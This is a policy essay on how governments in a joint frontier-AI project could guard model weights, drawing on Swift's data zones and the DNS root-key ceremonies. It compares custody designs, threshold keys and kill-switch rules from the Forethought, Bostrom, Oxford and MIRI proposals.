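The American centre no longer stores the messages that had caused most of the trouble. But the Swiss centre still holds a complete set, because it backs up both zones. Swift could have avoided this by backing up the Trans-Atlantic zone at a fourth centre, in Canada for example, so that no country held everything. Its members presumably worried less about Switzerland as a host than about the United States, and a fourth centre would have cost more.

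Once the zones took effect, around the end of 2009, subpoenas to the American centre no longer reached intra-European messages, and the US government had to negotiate for access. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A second took effect that August. The Treasury sends each request to Swift with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is justified and as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, Swift has to supply the data. The Treasury may not request data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, and it may search the data only for people with a suspected link to terrorism. Overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block individual searches.

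The agreement restored much of the access the zones had taken away, and batches of European messages went to Washington again. The Europeans had gained a say in the terms. I think that was worth having, since they had none in 2001, but it depended on their ability to withhold something the Americans wanted.

A joint AI project would find it hard to copy this solution. Messages between French banks don't depend on messages between American banks, so Swift could sort its records by customer and run each zone separately. But a model needs all its layers for every answer, whoever asks. The project could train a separate model for each region, but then each region's host would have a complete model.

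Swift encrypts messages in transit and in storage, but for some services its central systems decrypt them to check their contents before passing them on. A court can order an operator to hand over any data the operator can read, including model weights if they are readable at the site running the model.

### The root key and its keyholders

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the server's numerical address in the domain name system. A forged answer could send them to a fraudulent site, so engineers added digital signatures to the system. The root, at the top, certifies the keys of domains such as .org, which in turn certify the keys of the domains below them.

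The chain starts with the root key signing key, or root key. This key has a public half, which software around the world uses to check signatures, and a private half, which makes them. Anyone with the private half could forge the start of the chain.

ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the naming system, is responsible for the key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages it as part of a set of functions known as IANA. PTI keeps the private half in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can sign data without revealing the key. The modules stay offline and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to *Signing the root in public* (2025), a volunteer's account published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry.

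The volunteers take part because internet users outside the United States might not trust an American organisation to guard the key alone. Each of the two sites has seven Crypto Officers, and any three can activate a module there. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares, and any five can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. The volunteers can't be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone (the list of top-level domains). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current volunteers under 17 countries, including China, Brazil and Zimbabwe. Only three are from the United States (one officer at the eastern site and two holders of recovery shares), so Americans alone can't meet any of the thresholds.

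PTI brings the officers together about four times a year for a signing ceremony. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that it wants to use in the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who has to be present:

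1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the modules and the officers' credentials.
3. At least three officers unlock their deposit boxes, take out their credentials and insert them into a module with a PIN.
4. The module signs Verisign's keys, and the signatures go back to Verisign.

That takes at least seven people in four roles. The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026 and was scheduled to last four and a half hours. PTI broadcast it live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides footage from three cameras, the annotated script and the computer logs. The log times suggest that the signing itself took about a quarter of an hour.

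### What the United States could still do

The other site is in El Segundo, California, so both are under the same government. PTI can't change this by itself, because ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires it to keep its primary operations and systems in the United States, with at least two widely separated sites there.

| What somebody would need | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Modules containing the complete root key | Virginia and California |
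| Officers' credentials for activating the modules | Deposit boxes in the same safe rooms |
| Physical keys to the boxes | With the officers |
| Encrypted backups of the root key | The operator's facilities |
| Recovery shares | With seven volunteers, in scattered locations |

The officers take home only the keys to the boxes that hold their credentials, and a government that controlled the building could drill the boxes open. It would also need the officers' shared PIN, which a court could order the American officer at the Virginia site to reveal. The government might then be able to sign whatever it liked without any foreign officer's consent.

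It would have more trouble extracting the key from the module. The key leaves only in encrypted form, and decrypting a backup takes five recovery shares, at least three of them from people listed outside the United States. But a government that can make the module sign doesn't need to extract the key. It could sign a false key for the root zone and use that key to deceive computers whose internet traffic it can intercept.

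IANA designed the combinations of people so that, if 5% of them are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, and the rest of the protection comes from needing staff in other roles as well. The estimate assumes that people turn dishonest independently, but a court order to ICANN and PTI could reach the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers on the same day.

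A government could also obstruct the ceremony without touching the key. In April 2025, George Michaelson, an Australian officer at the Virginia site, warned in *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”* that visa problems might keep enough volunteers away to prevent a quorum. The operator had used a smaller quorum during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Michaelson feared that doing so routinely would reduce trust in the operator.

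If the root key became unavailable, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. The options after that are worse. Domain Incite reported that the last resort in an ICANN contingency plan was to stop signing the root and ask operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks, with a high risk of widespread outages.

Michaelson asked ICANN to consider putting a module outside the United States and suggested Geneva or Singapore. In ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025), the review team replied that the subject was outside its remit and that it would pass the comment on. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, work has since started on two comments in the team's final report, and Michaelson's is probably one of them.

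With a site in Geneva, the United States could no longer shut down every module. But the site would also put a complete copy of the key in Switzerland, with the officers' credentials in deposit boxes in the same kind of safe room, so two governments could misuse the key instead of one. The operator could reduce that risk by having the officers keep their credentials at home, as the holders of recovery shares already do, but a lost suitcase or a refused visa would then be more likely to delay a ceremony.

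For a joint AI project, the location of the key shares therefore matters as much as the nationality of their holders. Splitting the key to the weights among five governments protects very little if all five keep their shares in a safe at the data centre.

### A key that can stay in its box

The root key is much easier to guard than a model. It is a 2,048-bit number, or 256 bytes, and a 2-terabyte weight file is almost eight billion times as large. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace it with a type of key that needs only 32 bytes. One small module can hold the whole key and do all the calculations with it, but nobody has yet built the equivalent for a frontier model.

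PTI also rarely uses the key. Its four ceremonies take four and a half hours each, or 18 hours a year, and the modules can stay switched off in a safe the rest of the time. A site that runs 500 copies of a model and restarts each one monthly would have to hold about 16 ceremonies a day if every restart needed one. The site could automate the approvals, but that would remove the witnesses who make the root ceremony convincing.

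A ceremony would suit decisions that come up a few times a year, such as releasing the key to a new version of the weights or replacing the holders' shares. The partners could film the ceremony and publish the logs, as PTI does, because the secret never appears on screen. But the cameras wouldn't show what the host did with the weights afterwards.

Deletion is also more credible for the root key than for model weights. PTI destroyed two old modules at the El Segundo ceremony in August 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the previous root key for April 2027. Because a root key is generated inside a module and leaves only in encrypted form, witnesses have a fairly short list of places where a copy could be. Model weights may have passed through the memory of thousands of chips before anyone tries to delete them.

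Most importantly, the world can stop trusting a stolen root key. The new key took over on 11 October 2026, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old one. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the operator aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours in an emergency and give users at least 30 days to install it. If a government seized every module and backup, PTI couldn't revoke the key automatically, because that requires the old key's signature. The people who run the checking software would have to change their settings by hand, but they wouldn't need that government's permission.

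A stolen model would go on working whether or not anyone else trusted it.

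## Designs for a joint project: spread, concentrate, divide or share

Governments that want to jointly own a frontier model must decide where complete, readable copies of it may exist. They can spread full copies across balanced sites, concentrate the model at one or a few guarded sites, spread the chips but divide custody of the weights, or share a full copy with every member.

### Four designs compared

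Spreading full copies is closest to the 1946 plan, and its best feature is resilience. Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* argues for a network of non-profit labs partly to avoid a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. The weakness is that any host can secretly copy the whole model. Defenders can reply that copying the model leaves the balance of chips between partners unchanged. That is a fair answer if the partners mainly fear domination, but a poor one if they fear catastrophic misuse.

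Belfield prefers to concentrate the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. A cluster spread over several countries would be less efficient and harder to secure, and its owners would find it harder to show that nobody was training a secret model. In an experiment Belfield cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. The draft rule that keeps each Weight Enclave in one building also favours concentration.

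The obvious danger is that the host country will betray its partners. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The partners could reduce this risk by choosing a host that would gain little from betrayal. A country with few chips could copy the model but not run it widely. A country whose own companies already had equally good models would gain little from the weights, though it could still cut off its partners.

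If the partners divide custody of the weights, a host that seizes its site gets some chips and an encrypted copy of the weights. But the weights are decrypted when the site runs the model, and today's chips can't reliably stop a host with a laboratory from reading them. The partners could instead permanently assign each country a block of the model's layers, though the model would then answer more slowly.

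Sharing removes the members' motive for stealing the weights, because they already have them, and no member has to prove that it kept no copy. In one version that Belfield describes, the project sends the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium to power stations. Under this version, inspectors check that the licensees don't copy the model or train it for dangerous uses, but they could easily miss a copied file. If each of nine members' copies has a 2% chance of getting out each year, there is a 17% chance a year that at least one does.

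The partners could limit the damage by sharing only models that a free download would soon match, and keeping newer ones under tighter custody.

| Design | What a host gains by seizing its site | Main weakness | Best suited to partners who fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread full copies | Its share of the chips and the whole model | Any host can copy unnoticed | Losing the only copy |
| Concentrate | All the project's chips there and the whole model | One government can exclude the rest | Theft by outsiders |
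| Divide custody | Its share of the chips, with an encrypted file or one block | Complete weights are readable in use | Domination by a host |
| Share with every member | Its share of the chips, but no new weights | Every member can leak or misuse the model | Dependence on another member |

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan for divided custody is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is named after Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s.

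The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip supply. The plan leaves Taiwan out as a founder so that China could join more easily later. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be.

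Its main rules are:

- The United States gets 52% of the votes, in line with its investment, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing receive 10% of the equity, and other investors can buy the remaining 23%, though companies get no votes.
- A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.
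- Half the compute is in the United States and the rest is in other founding countries.
- Leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches in the data centres.
- "If technically feasible", the project encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part of what is needed to unlock them. Two-thirds of the founders must agree to do so.

The switches and the divided weights are meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as the American government taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Other security measures would keep non-members from stealing the model.

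The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, the author concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. A milder option is that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its share. The author has also become more hesitant about an international project at all, because the speed-up from AI improving its own software may be relatively small, and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

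The siting rule does little to prevent the defection that worries the author. If the United States seized the half of the chips on its territory, it would have as many as the other eight founders combined, even before counting its much larger national stock. Letting founders destroy their own chips would help only if they owned some in American data centres, since destroying chips at home would weaken only themselves. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on the switches and the keys.

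The original Intelsat protected its smaller members through its voting rules. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win the support of at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock, some decisions needed only 8.5% more, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

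The draft treaty attached to the AGI plan is weaker than the plan. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but drops the requirement that two-thirds of the founders also approve, and it doesn't mention kill switches or divided weights. With 52%, the United States would fall almost 15 percentage points short of two-thirds. But if companies bought all of the 23% on offer and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to make every major decision alone.

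### Six founders out of nine

Unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of the nine founders, so six would have to cooperate and any four could block this. The United States would have most of the votes but only one of the nine key shares, the same as New Zealand, so it would need five other founders to unlock the weights.

Under the same rule, any six of the other eight founders could also open the weights without the United States, which the voting rules forbid because they could never reach two-thirds of the votes without it. To prevent this, the project could encrypt the weights twice, once with an American key and once with a key that any five of the other eight could rebuild. Both sides would then have to agree to open the weights, but the United States could lock everyone else out by withholding its key.

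Whether the rule restrains Washington depends on how independently the other countries decide. If the American government pressed all eight to unlock the model, and each had a 20% chance of giving in regardless of the others, the chance of at least five giving in would be only about 1%. But these countries are close allies or intelligence partners of the United States, and a crisis might lead several of them to give in together.

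If the other four members of the intelligence partnership sided with the United States, it would need only one more country. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block it only if all four refused. Belfield notes that East Asian allies rely on American protection against China and doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. If Japan and South Korea also sided with the United States, it would have seven shares.

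The allies have some leverage of their own, since they could withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten to leave. Forethought chose the four supply-chain countries because they have this kind of power. Counting all eight allies as American votes would therefore be too pessimistic, though they aren't fully independent safeguards either. China would be a more independent holder, but Forethought presumes the United States would reject it as a founder, and Belfield considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable.

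### Who can act in an emergency

Requiring six approvals is risky if the partners need the model quickly, for example to find the flaw behind a cyberattack. If each founder had an 80% chance of answering within an hour, and everyone who answered said yes, the project would still fail to get six approvals within the hour about 9% of the time.

Intelsat's deadlock rule would be hard to apply to a key split into shares. A treaty can lower a voting threshold after 60 days, but the number of shares needed to use a key doesn't change with time. If the key needs six shares, the founders could prepare a second set that needs only five, but any five founders could use that set immediately unless something else enforced the wait.

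Stopping a model should be easier than starting it, but perhaps not so easy that one government can do it alone. Forethought's design gives every founder access to the kill switches but doesn't specify whether one founder could act alone. If it could, and each founder had a 2% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing control of it, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be 17% per year.

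Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a way to spread this power. Participating countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries took part and the centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding theirs. Raising the minimum to six would let any four do so. Like the expiring allowances, this would stop the chips but would not protect weights that a host had already copied.

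In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that technical staff in a single American government project, as well as its leaders, be able to trigger an emergency pause. Staff working with a model would be the first to see a dangerous ability. As a precedent for fast warnings, the report cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

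A joint project would need to alert all nine governments at the same time. Otherwise the host could act before its partners knew what was happening. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends preparing responses to stolen weights and to an internal power grab, which would spare the founders from negotiating their first steps during the crisis.

### What the rules would have to settle

Forethought doesn't specify where the founders would decrypt the weights. With half the compute in the United States, American sites would presumably run the model every day, and the founders would routinely approve its decryption there. An American government that could read the weights from the chips would then not need the other founders' shares of the key.

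The founders could give each country a ninth of the layers, so that the whole model is never decrypted in any one place. But with half the chips in the United States, the system would run at about 56% of full speed, and seven-eighths of the American chips would sit idle.

Control over the software matters as much as control over the keys, because a program that loads the weights can also leak them. Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as contractors, so American companies would write or own most of the code. The founders could require six signatures on each new version. Urgent security fixes might need only three, but would expire unless three more people signed within a week. Engineers in two countries could also build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. A match would show that the program came from that code, but people outside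 the contractor would still have to check the code for hidden leaks.

New checkpoints are awkward to handle because training produces so many. Saving one every hour for 100 days would create 2,400 files, or about 58 petabytes at 24 terabytes each. The training software could encrypt each file with the founders' public key without anyone's approval. But reloading one after a crash would require the founders' approval, so a run that crashed daily would need 100 approvals.

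In a workable compromise, the training site would hold temporary keys for its last few checkpoints, while older files and the finished model would be under the founders' key. A shared register could record each checkpoint's fingerprint and location, so inspectors would know which files should exist. The training host could still copy a recent checkpoint before its temporary key expired, so the partners would have to trust that host more than the others.

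When one member leaves, the others can issue new shares and erase their old ones. Opening the weights would still take six shares, since two-thirds of the remaining eight rounds up to six. If four members left at once before handing over their shares, the remaining five couldn't open the weights. Six members leaving together could take the model with them. The founders should therefore replace the shares as soon as any member gives notice, and erase the keys at that member's data centre before its access ends. The departing member's researchers would still know the project's methods.

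The rules also affect whether members want to stay. Long and colleagues point out that a group can charge for access and share the revenue as long as nobody can take the model away. A member that leaves loses access unless it has its own copy, which it can keep using for free.

Forethought's draft treaty would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiation reduced American influence at Intelsat, but a country that hosted half the compute after AGI arrived might be in a much stronger position to demand changes.

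Whatever rules they adopt, the partners can't prove that nobody kept an earlier copy of a model, but they can reduce the risk by training a new one under joint custody from its first random weights. Buying an existing model would be quicker, but its developer, cloud provider and home government might all have copies. During training, inspectors could count the storage drives and compare their contents with the register, and the project could protect employees who report secret copying. Even with these measures, the partners should plan as though the training host has a copy, and choose a host only if they could tolerate that.

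### Shareholders instead of sites

Bostrom's main proposal relies more on spreading ownership than on spreading sites. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any country. Influential investors at home and abroad would then lose money if the host government seized the company. This approach uses existing property law, needs no treaty to begin and could raise much of its money privately.

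Bostrom includes data centres and weights in other countries as additional protection. If the United States broke its promises, foreign governments could seize the company's data centres on their territory. The threat of seizure might discourage American expropriation, but only if the United States would care about losing those data centres.

Shareholding gives less protection against copying. A government could copy the weights and leave every share with its owner, and investors might never find out. It could also use the model for military work without taking the company's profits. Bostrom recognises that governments have many ways to control a company without formally nationalising it. Wide ownership gives powerful people a reason to oppose such control, but investors who profit from government contracts might not object.

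### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that can't sustain frontier development alone. The partners would build a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, and use as little foreign-owned compute as possible.

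The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly. They would also need an agreement on trade secrets, which frontier companies rely on more than patents. The memo focuses mainly on dependence on American or Chinese systems, so it discusses suppliers outside the partnership much more than a member that seizes a core facility.

Balancing chips among members might work better in this group than in Forethought's, because no member would have anything like the American stock. A host that seized one core facility would still face partners with comparable resources. The group's weakness is its limited computing power. Abecassis and colleagues cite figures showing that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The group would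 also depend on American chips. The memo relies on new European data centres and on finding better methods, and argues that the partnership would be useful even if it didn't lead.

Seven European countries have launched a joint project of this kind, the non-profit European Future AI Lab in Paris, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading compute cluster would cost $10.8 billion in 2027, so the lab would need far more money, or much more efficient methods, to reach the frontier.

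### Not building the next model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit the development that the other plans try to share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and existing models could keep running.

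If the partners built no new frontier model, they would have no new weights to protect. But methods could still improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and verify compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research that governments might prohibit because it could help someone evade monitoring. But a joint project would need the same methods to train a model that no host ever holds whole, so a ban could rule out one of the more promising forms of divided custody.

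The plan also has to start early enough. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model is already dangerous to run, or can substantially automate AI research, governments must control its use as well as further training. METR found that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that it may already be too late to control only further training.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, which are much milder measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

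Even a ban leaves a version of the 1946 siting problem. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training on the chips in its territory and might finish before the others could stop it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspections and enforcement, so that people can go on using AI models they consider safe.
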